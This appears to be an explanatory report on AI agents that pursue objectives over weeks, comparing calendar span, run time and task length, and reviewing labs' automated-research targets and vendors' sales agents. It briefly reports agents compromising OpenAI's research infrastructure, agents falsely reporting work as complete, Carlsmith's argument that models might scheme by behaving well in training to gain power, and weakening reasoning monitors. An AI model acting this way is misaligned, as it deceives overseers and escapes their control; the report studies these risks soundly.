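# Industry roadmaps and customer demand for AI agents that pursue objectives over weeks or months

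## What it means for an agent to pursue an objective for weeks

A long-running AI agent is a software system, built around a language model, that works towards a goal for days, weeks or months. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a request and stops, it receives its goal once and returns to it many times, often with nobody watching. It can also act on the world by sending email, changing records or placing orders. AI companies already sell early versions, and some say more ambitious ones are close, including automated researchers, AI "coworkers" and whole companies run by agents.

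Salesforce, which sells software for keeping track of customers, has one such product, a sales agent called Hunter. Rijo (2026), in *Salesforce agents gain a runtime that pursues goals over weeks, not chats*, reported in September that six of the company's seven prebuilt agents were on general sale and that Hunter, the seventh, would stay in a pilot until November. In *Meet Hunter, Your New Outbound Sales Agent*, Salesforce promises that Hunter plans its work and then carries it out "over weeks and months". That phrase could describe an agent that works for three weeks without a break or a program that checks a database for one minute every Monday.

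### The basic terms

A language model takes in text and produces text. On its own, it keeps nothing from one exchange to the next. A chatbot appears to remember a conversation only because the software resends all the earlier messages to the model with each new one. The model can process only a limited amount of text at one time, and this limit is called its context window.

An agent is a model that works in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as searching a customer database. The surrounding software performs the search and returns the result to the model as more text, and the model chooses its next action. The loop continues until the model signals that it has finished or the software stops it. Coding agents and personal assistants mostly share this design, as Prakash (2026) notes in *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*.

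A session is the transcript of the messages and tool calls in one continuous piece of work. It is easily confused with a context window, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (2026) devotes a section to the difference. Software can store a session of any length, but the context window limits how much of it the model can use at once, so a long session may well contain a fact that is no longer in the context window.

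Until recently, most agents did all their work in one session. When a task outgrows a single session, according to Osmani's *Long-running Agents*, the model tends to lose earlier information, report work as complete when it is not, or reintroduce a bug it fixed a few turns before. Osmani describes a long-running agent as one that makes progress across many sessions and must leave its workspace in good enough order for the next session to continue.

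The harness, the software around the model, connects the sessions. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) lists the loop, the tools, context management and guardrails as parts of the harness. A harness can also be specific to a trade. The one Salesforce describes for sales agents contains a company's sales method, connections to its customer records, a library of skills such as account research and proposal drafting, and rules about which actions need a person's approval.

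A standing objective is a goal that an agent keeps working towards across many sessions until the agent meets it, it expires or somebody withdraws it. Some objectives expire on a known date, such as "Rescue these deals before the quarter ends", while others have no end, such as "Keep the factory's parts in stock", the job of an imaginary purchasing agent in Prakash's example. In current products, the objective persists mainly as stored text. The harness saves it with notes on progress and gives both to the model at the start of each new session. Salesforce says Hunter's memory is stored on the customer records, not in a chat window. The model and harness therefore pursue the objective together, and how much each contributes to the persistence is an open question.

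### Four quantities that "weeks" can mean

Buyers usually hear first about the calendar span, which is the time from when an objective is set to when it ends, including all the time the agent does nothing. Prakash's purchasing agent collects quotes from suppliers, waits two days for a manager to approve a price, places the order and then waits three weeks for the goods. Its span is more than three weeks, and it spends nearly all of that time waiting.

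Run time is the time the agent spends working, and it can be much shorter than the calendar span. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) says that an always-on agent "spends most of its time asleep", meaning that the model is not running and costs nothing. An event or a timer starts a stretch of work, which Anthropic calls a run, and the agent saves what happened at the end of it. Cloudflare's *Long running agents*, documentation for developers who rent the company's computing platform, gives an example of 10,000 agents that are each active 1% of the time, so only about 100 are running at any moment. A long calendar span therefore costs little to provide and is, on its own, weak evidence of what the model can do.

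Human-equivalent task length measures a task's difficulty by the time a skilled person would need to complete it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses this measure to define a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. For instance, METR would expect a model with a 50% time horizon of 27 hours to succeed half the time on a task that takes a human expert 27 hours.

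That number measures how long a task takes humans, though people often mistake it for an agent's run time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* answers "No" to the question of whether it shows how long an agent can act on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, so a 27-hour task may occupy an agent for only a few hours. Even Prakash, who distinguishes his "long horizon" from the common benchmark number, describes that number as how long an agent can keep working without interruption. If he means METR's figure, that description is wrong.

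Many short tasks do not make one long task. METR gives the example of a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems, which it treats as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could divide them up and work in parallel. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

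It can also take a long time to learn whether the work succeeded. A programmer can run a program and see within minutes whether it passes its tests, but the purchasing agent's choice of supplier can't be judged until the parts arrive three weeks later. A choice of research direction may take years to judge. Until a mistake becomes visible, the agent's supervisor cannot correct it. The delay also matters to developers, who have improved models at coding and mathematics with reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for success. This method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review.

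### A sales agent over one quarter

Suppose a company has forty stalled deals, and on the first day of the quarter a sales manager tells an agent to rescue as many as it can before the quarter ends. The harness starts the agent twice a day and gives it ten minutes each time. At the start of each run, the model receives the objective, the notes from earlier runs and any news, such as a customer's reply or a cancelled meeting. In one run, it drafts two emails, asks the manager to approve a discount, updates the customer records, writes notes for the next run and stops.

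An agent that makes 180 ten-minute runs over 90 days works for a total of 30 hours, or 1.4% of the 2,160 hours in that period. Its seller could truthfully advertise that it pursues a goal for a whole quarter, even though it never works for more than ten minutes at a stretch.

In a hypothetical case, an agent uses one session to finish a software task that would take a skilled human 27 hours. An illustrative assumption is that agents do both kinds of work five times as fast as people.

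| | Sales agent | Software task |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar span | 13 weeks | about 5½ hours |
| Run time | 30 hours, in 180 runs | about 5½ hours, in one session |
| Human-equivalent task length | 50 minutes for each run; unclear for the whole | 27 hours |
| Delay before the result is known | up to 13 weeks | minutes |

The sales agent's total run time is more than five times the software agent's, and its calendar span is about 400 times as long. But the software task may be much harder, because its agent has to complete a long chain of decisions, each depending on the ones before, so one bad early choice can spoil everything after it.

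The sales agent's entry in the table is "unclear" because its work could be counted as one long task or many short ones. At five times human speed, the agent does the equivalent of 150 hours of a salesperson's work in the quarter. If a different temporary worker could come in for every run, read the notes and carry on without loss, then by METR's standard this is a 50-minute task done 180 times. A good deal of sales work is probably like that, but some of it is not. For example, the manager may allow only a few large discounts in the quarter, and holding one back in week four for a customer who might need it in week ten takes a judgement about the quarter as a whole. The more such judgements the job contains, the closer it comes to one long task, and their number can't be inferred from how many weeks the job lasts.

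The two jobs also fail in different ways. The sales agent is vulnerable at the handover between runs, because if the notes from one run leave out a promise to a customer, every later run proceeds without it. The situation can also change while the agent is idle, as it does for Prakash's purchasing agent when a supplier raises the price after the order is placed, or doesn't answer. The software agent faces few of these problems in its five and a half hours. So a model with a 27-hour time horizon might still do badly over a quarter, and a much weaker model could keep working for years if its task were simple enough and its harness reliable.

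The slow feedback also makes the sales agent's errors harder to find. An email sent in week one may annoy a customer who lets the contract lapse in week twelve, after the agent has sent a hundred more emails in the same tone. Even a signed contract is weak evidence that the agent helped, because the customer might have signed anyway. To measure the agent's contribution, the company would have to leave some of the stalled deals alone and compare the results.

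### Why alignment researchers care

Customer demand for agents with long objectives also matters to alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines the possibility that a model might behave well in training as a strategy for gaining power later. Such a model would have to care about results beyond the "episode", the period over which training directly penalises a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. Carlsmith thinks developers will plausibly train models towards long-term goals on purpose, because "people want optimization power specifically applied to long-term goals", such as a company's profit over the coming year. In his view, such training makes the goals that motivate scheming more likely. He also points out that a developer who waits a year to reward each attempt at raising a year's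 profit will run out of time. Developers might instead reward short-term steps that look promising, or build agents out of models that nobody has trained directly on the long-term result. The sales agent above could be of this last kind, since the harness supplies its objective as text, so sales of such agents do not by themselves show that developers are training long-term goals into models. Roadmaps and purchases are evidence about whether people want AI systems to work towards distant results and whether developers will respond, but they do not show whether the training would produce misaligned goals.

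### Three positions

The research laboratories argue that agents will take over a growing share of AI research, and OpenAI has set March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher. The companies that sell agents make a broader commercial case that AI coworkers will hold lasting responsibilities inside a business and that agents will eventually run businesses themselves. Sceptics think long unsupervised work is oversold. The three camps disagree about what customers are buying, how much of an agent's persistence comes from the model rather than the harness, whether success on long, checkable tasks carries over to work that lasts for weeks, and what to conclude from the cases in which people have left agents running.

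## The research laboratories' case that AI research can be automated by 2028

OpenAI and Anthropic both expect AI systems to do a growing share of the work of building their successors, and both publish figures to show that this has begun. Their case starts from the daily work of AI researchers, who write code, launch experiments, watch training runs and work out why something broke. Agents can already do much of this. As models improve, researchers give them larger tasks, and this work yields better models that can take on still larger tasks. The industry calls the end point recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI models design and build the next generation with little human help.

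OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a progress report dated 6 September, gives the company's reasons for wanting to automate AI research. Automation could lower the cost of advanced AI, and a system that can do AI research could also work on alignment and on defences against dangerous agents. OpenAI concedes in the report that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement (RSI) safely.

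### Targets and dates

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a livestream that it was "plausible" the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. A news report from the time, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028*, described the company as "tracking toward" both, a slightly stronger claim. OpenAI said the researcher would deliver larger research projects autonomously.

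Anthropic's dated prediction covers AI in general, including its use in research. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, chief executive Dario Amodei described an AI that could independently carry out assigned tasks lasting hours, days or weeks. The company told the US government in March 2025 that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027. Co-founder Jack Clark wrote in May 2026 that he saw a 60% chance of recursive self-improvement by the end of 2028.

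Some outsiders now expect faster progress than OpenAI does. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They write for the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*.

| Who | Date set | Target or forecast | Due | Position in early December 2026 |
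|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | March 2025 | AI that works on its own on tasks lasting hours, days or weeks | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Due now; in August, Claude did none of Anthropic's measured research work fully autonomously |
| OpenAI | October 2025 | Automated research intern | September 2026 | OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had met the goal |
| OpenAI | October 2025 | Automated AI researcher, which delivers larger projects autonomously | March 2028 | Open; OpenAI reports "strong progress" |
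| AI Futures Project | April 2026 | Automated coder, which a company would sooner keep than all its human software engineers | Mid-2028 (median) | Open; the group has since become more bullish |
| Jack Clark, Anthropic | May 2026 | Recursive self-improvement (60% chance) | End of 2028 | Open |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | Open |

The targets differ so much in difficulty that their dates can't be compared directly. A company could have OpenAI's intern and still need all its researchers. The superhuman AI researcher is at the other extreme. The AI Futures Project defines it roughly as AI that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.

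### OpenAI's evidence

Much of what OpenAI published in September was about how heavily its staff use agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure. Agents were running for a total of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, their total run time had been less than the time people worked.

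These numbers kept rising. OpenAI published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), on 18 November. By October, median use had reached $2,400 a day, and agents ran for an average of 5.7 workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). More than two thirds of researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents at once.

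High usage shows that researchers find agents worth running, but it is a poor measure of how much research gets done. Four agents that each run for six hours count as three agent-workdays even if three of the agents produce nothing useful. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) translates the 3.1 figure into more than three days of "research output" for each human day, a stronger claim than OpenAI made. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* offers a better interpretation of the ratio, as a measure of how much work OpenAI hands to agents rather than how many researchers they could replace.

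Some evidence suggests that the work is useful. In August 2026, OpenAI's active experimenters each ran more experiments than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025, although they also had much more computing power. Teams that hold office hours to help colleagues with broken experiments noticed falling attendance, and one team stopped holding office hours. In a survey of 101 people for the November report, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the most capable agents.

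OpenAI also tried to measure success directly. An AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded at tasks researchers delegated to them, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a human would probably have needed. It excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one human intervention. Kahn mistakes the estimates of human time for the time the agents took.

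The November report has figures for tasks that agents completed with nobody stepping in, which The Rundown AI gives as follows.

| Estimated human time | Success without intervention, March 2026 | Success without intervention, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The longest tasks in this comparison would take a person one working day, and agents working on their own failed on most of them. OpenAI's definition of an intern includes tasks that take "a few days".

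The rate of improvement supports OpenAI's case better than the current success rate does. In both months, doubling the length of a task lowered the success rate by 10 or 11 percentage points. Success on the longer tasks rose by 22 points in seven months, equivalent to about two doublings in task length, or one every three to four months. At this pace, the 17 months from October 2026 to March 2028 would bring about five more doublings. By this rough projection, agents would then complete, without help, about a third of the tasks that take a skilled person three to six working weeks. If task length doubled only once every seven months, they would complete the same share of tasks that take roughly 20 to 45 hours.

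OpenAI's own figures give the March 2028 target some support. But the projection is fragile because it extrapolates two months of data over a year and a half, and researchers choose which tasks to delegate. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI's mix of tasks changed between March and October, so some of the improvement may come from researchers learning what agents are good at. The figures also leave out tasks that nobody would consider giving to an agent.

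Those jobs probably include a lot of planning. OpenAI classified the text its agents produced under six stages of AI research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Code for research and infrastructure dominated in January. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the text. Measuring by text understates the importance of planning, since a decision to abandon a research direction may take one sentence, while the code for a training run may take thousands of lines. But OpenAI also reports that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue, so planning's share is probably small because people make those decisions.

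Even a small share of human work can limit the speed of a whole project. Suppose agents do 80% of the work ten times as fast as people, and people do the remaining 20% at their old speed. The project then takes 28% as long as before, so it is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if the agents' part took no time, the project would be only five times as fast. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks. It therefore warns that overall progress will probably not keep up with its measures of code and experiments.

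### Who judged the intern

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected, the day after the September announcement, that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the result. The objection is fair, and an apparent change in the definition strengthens it. In March 2026, OpenAI was aiming for an "autonomous" intern that could tackle limited research problems, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Unveils Roadmap to Build a Fully Automated AI Researcher*. By September, the intern was a system that carries out well-defined research tasks "under human direction". Particle.news may have paraphrased loosely, but if it didn't, the change helped OpenAI, because a task in which a researcher had to step in three times could count under the September wording but would hardly count as autonomous.

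The definition also doesn't specify a success rate, so a system that completed one in ten of the few-day tasks it received would arguably satisfy it. OpenAI has probably met the goal as written, but that goal was easy to meet, and the announcement adds little to the case for 2028.

The success rates in the November report are harder to dismiss. They exclude every task that a human had to rescue, and the report includes figures that a company trying to look good might have withheld, along with complaints from OpenAI's researchers about agents' research judgement and "AI slop". An outside evaluator could still improve on it by taking a random sample of the same tasks and regrading the results without seeing the classifier's verdicts. Until somebody does this, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how often the classifier counts a plausible-looking failure as a success.

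### Anthropic's figures and METR's assessment

Anthropic instead measures the share of its research and development that its model Claude leads. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that every leading laboratory publish such figures. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, explains how Anthropic built its index. The company drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, messages and other documents, and grouped them under 542 headings. One copy of Claude investigated how staff did each kind of work, and another rated that work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

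By this measure, Claude led about 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work reached at least the level the scale calls collaboration, and none was fully autonomous. One weakness of the method is that Claude both gathers and grades the evidence, and it might well overrate its own contribution. But a steady bias would affect both months, so it can't easily explain such a steep rise.

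Anthropic had made a similar case in June with cruder numbers. Tom's Hardware reported that the company's engineers were merging eight times as much code as in 2021–2025, and that Claude succeeded on 76% of the hardest and least specified coding tasks in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. It also reported that nobody had audited the figures and that they appeared days after Anthropic filed to go public. Anthropic itself wrote in *When AI builds itself* that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain.

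The best outside evidence comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equal to two and a half full-time people held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

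METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how fast Anthropic's score had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose between March 2024 and October 2025. The recent rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The result depends a good deal on the method. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform*, a set of comments on the forum LessWrong, and found that the points also fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models,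 followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. This matters for forecasting because a jump may never recur, whereas a steeper slope suggests that something is still making progress faster.

METR's staff guess that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. They are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it, but think other factors contributed in late 2025. The public cannot check most of their reasons. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers and may not carry over to messier work.

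Even with these doubts, METR's estimate implies a very large change in how fast Anthropic's researchers work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how large. She is employed by METR but did not work on the assessment. Her calculation treats a model's capability as the product of the computing power used to train it and the efficiency of the training methods:

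capability = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

If AI speeds up only the search for better methods, training compute keeps growing at its old rate, so efficiency must supply all the extra growth. To double the overall growth rate, efficiency must grow three times as fast if it used to supply half of the growth, or two and a half times as fast if it used to supply two thirds. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty.

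Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes a simple economic model in which the two matter equally:

rate of discovery = √(labour × experimental compute)

If experimental compute is unchanged, discovering methods two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much effective labour. Cotra raises this to about ten times because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. She notes that Anthropic's staff, asked informally, put the benefit they get from internal models at about twelve times. Neither number is precise. The calculation squares the research speed-up, which magnifies any error, so using METR's lower figure of 1.4 would give a far smaller answer.

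The assessment provides less evidence about agents that pursue an objective for weeks. METR found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers reported "signs of life". People and agents therefore produced the doubling together, possibly through thousands of short tasks that people set and checked.

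Anthropic's statements have moved closer to METR's. Its safety policy sets the threshold for "dramatic" acceleration at overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of the same report as less certain. Its central estimate was just under two, and METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. By early November, Anthropic was warning investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

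Anthropic's public statement was more modest than its private one, whereas people often suspect AI companies of exaggerating what their models can do. That is some reason to believe the acceleration is real, though a company also has a motive to place itself just below its own warning line.

### Forecasts of full automation in 2027

METR's assessment surprised many forecasters. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz was not surprised, partly because Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times when it released Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before he wrote.

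The AI Futures Project changed its view the most. At the start of the year, it used METR's time horizons to estimate when AI would replace human programmers. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he had cut the time horizon he thought it would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one. By August the group distrusted this method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, but their dates barely changed.

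Until November, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave a superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Then METR published its assessment, and all of the forecasters moved their estimates to 2027. If METR is right, they estimate, AI's acceleration of research is five months ahead of their *AI 2027* scenario. Extrapolating from Anthropic's index gives a similar date. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who projects that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and that the work could plausibly be almost fully automated by the end of that year.

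These forecasts support the laboratories' schedule less than independent forecasts would, because both rely on Anthropic's internal evidence, much of it secret. The AI Futures Project moved its dates because of METR's assessment, and Todd's projection uses data that Anthropic collected and Claude rated. Lifland and his colleagues also say that they published in a hurry and may have made modelling errors, although they doubt that these would change the broad conclusion. They moved their dates by more than a year within three months, which is perhaps the best guide to how uncertain any date is.

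### Safety as a limit on the schedule

The forecast for 2027 assumes that nobody deliberately slows down, but OpenAI has already had to slow down. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down a service it uses for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks.

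OpenAI added a further restriction on 7 August, moving work on a model called Astra to more secure environments after early evidence suggested that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training work OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the loss. Security rules therefore held back the most capable model far more than they held back training as a whole. This is a mixed result for the March 2028 target, since the automated researcher will presumably have to be one of the most capable models.

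A two-week pause matters little with eighteen months left in the schedule, but longer pauses are likely if monitoring gets worse. Kahn reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress. One of the main safeguards is to read the reasoning a model writes as it works, and Pachocki says this is becoming less reliable. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common, but he also thinks the best argument for training much smarter models quickly is the need to build defences. Kahn finds these positions hard to reconcile. Amodei has also called for the industry to slow down. If OpenAI misses its date, it may be hard to tell whether the technology fell short or the company deliberately slowed down.

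### What separates an intern from a researcher

An intern might be told to test whether a change to the training data improves the model's score on three benchmarks. Somebody else has chosen the question and decided what counts as an answer, and that person will notice if the result looks strange. A researcher might be told only to make the next model cheaper to train. She has to choose among dozens of ideas, most of them bad, and after three weeks without results she has to decide whether to give up or try a larger experiment. Small experiments can also mislead her, because some improvements disappear when the model gets bigger, and she may not find out for months.

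Kahn similarly describes OpenAI's planned researcher as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. The difference is thus partly in length and partly in judgement, and the evidence on judgement is mixed. The people interviewed for OpenAI's November report said that humans had come up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra. But they also said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped to produce key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last.

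More automated research would also need more checking. In October, OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, The Rundown AI reports. Mathematicians can find such errors by reading the proof, and a computer could check the proof OpenAI's agents produced for the Navier–Stokes problem. But the only comparable way to test whether a new training method will work on a much larger model is to train that model, which is slow and expensive.

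OpenAI's September report does not specify a project length, success rate or outside judge for the March 2028 target. It also describes the automated researcher as working "under human supervision", which could allow almost any amount of help. The company could therefore pick its best project of the year and announce that it had met the target.

For a more convincing test, OpenAI could choose in advance, say, twenty research problems that would each take a skilled team several weeks or months. It could give agents and human teams the same computing budget, state beforehand how much help the agents may receive, and record every intervention. Outside researchers would judge the results without knowing who had produced them, and OpenAI would try the promising ones on a large model. If the agents matched the human teams on most of the problems, with people doing little beyond setting the aim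 and approving major spending, it would be reasonable to call the system a researcher. If they did so only on problems where a program could score the answer, it would be more accurate to call the system a very fast intern.

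## The vendors' case for AI coworkers and companies run by agents

OpenAI and Anthropic want automated researchers mainly for their own laboratories. They compete with Salesforce, Amazon and Microsoft to sell other businesses agents for more ordinary work, such as pursuing sales, monitoring customer accounts and updating old software. The vendors argue that this work also requires long-term objectives, because business goals take months to reach and people don't have time to supervise every step. They also say that long tasks have become much cheaper.

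### The commercial argument

Salesforce makes the argument most directly. *Salesforce expands Agentforce with portfolio of AI agents* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces a September announcement in which the company argues that some of the most valuable work in a business doesn't fit into a single conversation. A salesperson may email a customer for weeks, learn that the budget has moved to another department and start again with somebody else. A chatbot can help with each step, but only if the salesperson remembers to ask. Salesforce wants its sales agent, Hunter, to keep track of the steps itself. Hunter is meant to turn a request such as the quarter-end rescue into a measurable goal, work out which steps need the salesperson's approval and revise its plan as circumstances change.

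Most of the customer results in the same announcement concern much shorter jobs. A help agent fully resolves half of the chat inquiries at a company called Engine, and another agent resolves 70% of administrative requests at Autism Queensland. The exception is Perk, where Hunter builds 60% of the sales pipeline, meaning the possible deals that a sales team is pursuing. Some of those deals may not close, and Perk's staff might have found some of the same customers themselves.

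Human attention is also in short supply. When Salesforce (2026) announced a wider partnership with OpenAI on 2 December, it described employees who must constantly monitor what has changed and decide what needs their attention. OpenAI's Dots, personal agents that keep working between conversations, would take over some of that monitoring. In Salesforce's example, a salesperson asks a dot to watch her most important accounts. If a customer's support problem becomes serious just before a meeting, the dot updates her briefing and sends it to her in Slack, Salesforce's workplace messaging service. It checks with her when it needs a decision or approval.

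Approvals become a problem for vendors who want to sell agents in large numbers. If a company runs 200 agents, and each asks for one approval a day that takes two minutes to consider, the approvals take 400 minutes, nearly a full working day for one person. With 2,000 agents, the company needs more than eight people working full-time on approvals. At that scale, customers have to let most actions go ahead without review or limit the agents to work that needs little approval.

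At the company's annual conference on 1 December, Matt Garman, chief executive of Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), said that if customers can't trust agents, "you are only going to use them for small tasks" (Albertson, 2026, *Agents at the center*). Garman had a commercial interest in raising the problem, since AWS was launching Greenlight, a product to keep agents within bounds. His remark is still a useful admission from a large seller that trust limits the length and size of the jobs customers will delegate.

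Long objectives also suit the way sellers charge. AWS has begun to offer a version of Anthropic's agent service, Claude Managed Agents, and oaoage's *Claude Managed Agents for Amazon Bedrock* (2026) explains that customers pay only for the model and the computing resources their agents use, not for the service itself. Under this pricing, a chatbot brings in money when somebody types a question, while an agent that runs twice a day for a quarter brings in money 180 times on one instruction. The sellers are surely aware of this, though they don't give it as a reason for building long-running agents.

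Customers may also save a great deal. Moore (2026), in *Weekly AI Dev News Digest*, reports that the software company Asana had put off rewriting its website tests for years because it expected the job to take at least five years and cost about $6 million. Up to four coding agents, starting from a five-sentence prompt, finished it in two weeks for about $12,000. The $6 million is a guess, since nobody had begun the job by hand, but the saving was large even if the guess was ten times too high. An engineer supervised the agents closely, checking their progress twice a day and reviewing every change before accepting it.

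Coding is an awkward example for vendors of agents that work for weeks, because better models finish coding work sooner. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that one tester used the model to convert 680,000 lines of code in less than a day, a job that would have taken an engineering team weeks. The jobs that will still take a quarter are mainly those in which the agent has to wait for other people, such as sales.

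### Requests from customers and the falling cost of long tasks

In November, Anthropic told developers that its customers had started to ask how to build always-on agents into their own products. It said some wanted to make existing agents more proactive and others wanted to build new ones. Anthropic attributes the renewed interest to falling costs and to models that are better at judging when to check in with a user.

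This is evidence of demand, though Anthropic sells the models and does not say how many customers asked. Those customers asked for proactive agents, which may not pursue objectives over weeks or months.

A customer testimonial in Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* has the same ambiguity. Mihir Garimella, co-founder of a company that uses the service, had built a system that tells sales teams which accounts to contact today. His customers wanted fresh answers regularly, so he now runs it with Anthropic's scheduling feature. They want an agent that runs repeatedly, but each run answers much the same short question.

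Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5 cost 78% less per solved task than its predecessor, Opus 5, on a long coding benchmark, and 40% less on typical work. The benchmark result compares two Anthropic models on one kind of work, so it doesn't show that every long task has become 78% cheaper. But there is good reason to expect costs to fall more on longer tasks.

An agent has to reread its transcript at every step. Anthropic stores this text in a cache to avoid processing it from scratch each time, and charges much less for reading it back. According to *Claude Opus 5.5* (Vonk, 2026), Opus 5.5 is 20% cheaper than Opus 5 for new input, output and writing to the cache. Reading from the cache is 60% cheaper, at $0.20 per million tokens (word fragments) instead of $0.50. Anthropic says these reads make up most of the cost of agentic work.

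If each step adds 1,000 tokens to the transcript, the number of tokens that an agent rereads over *n* steps is

1,000 × *n*(*n* − 1) / 2

A task with ten times as many steps therefore involves about a hundred times as much rereading. The costs below are based on the listed prices and assume that the model writes half of each step's new tokens and the rest are the results of its actions.

| Length of task | Cost with Opus 5 | Cost with Opus 5.5 | Saving |
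|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | $0.47 | $0.34 | 28% |
| 200 steps | $13.70 | $6.98 | 49% |

Both models use the same number of tokens in this example, so the saving is larger on the longer task only because rereading makes up more of its cost. Price cuts alone can't explain Anthropic's 78% saving, since no price fell by more than 60%. At these prices, Opus 5.5 must also have used at least 45% fewer tokens per solved task, with tokens weighted by their old prices. It might have taken fewer steps, written less or wasted less work on failed attempts.

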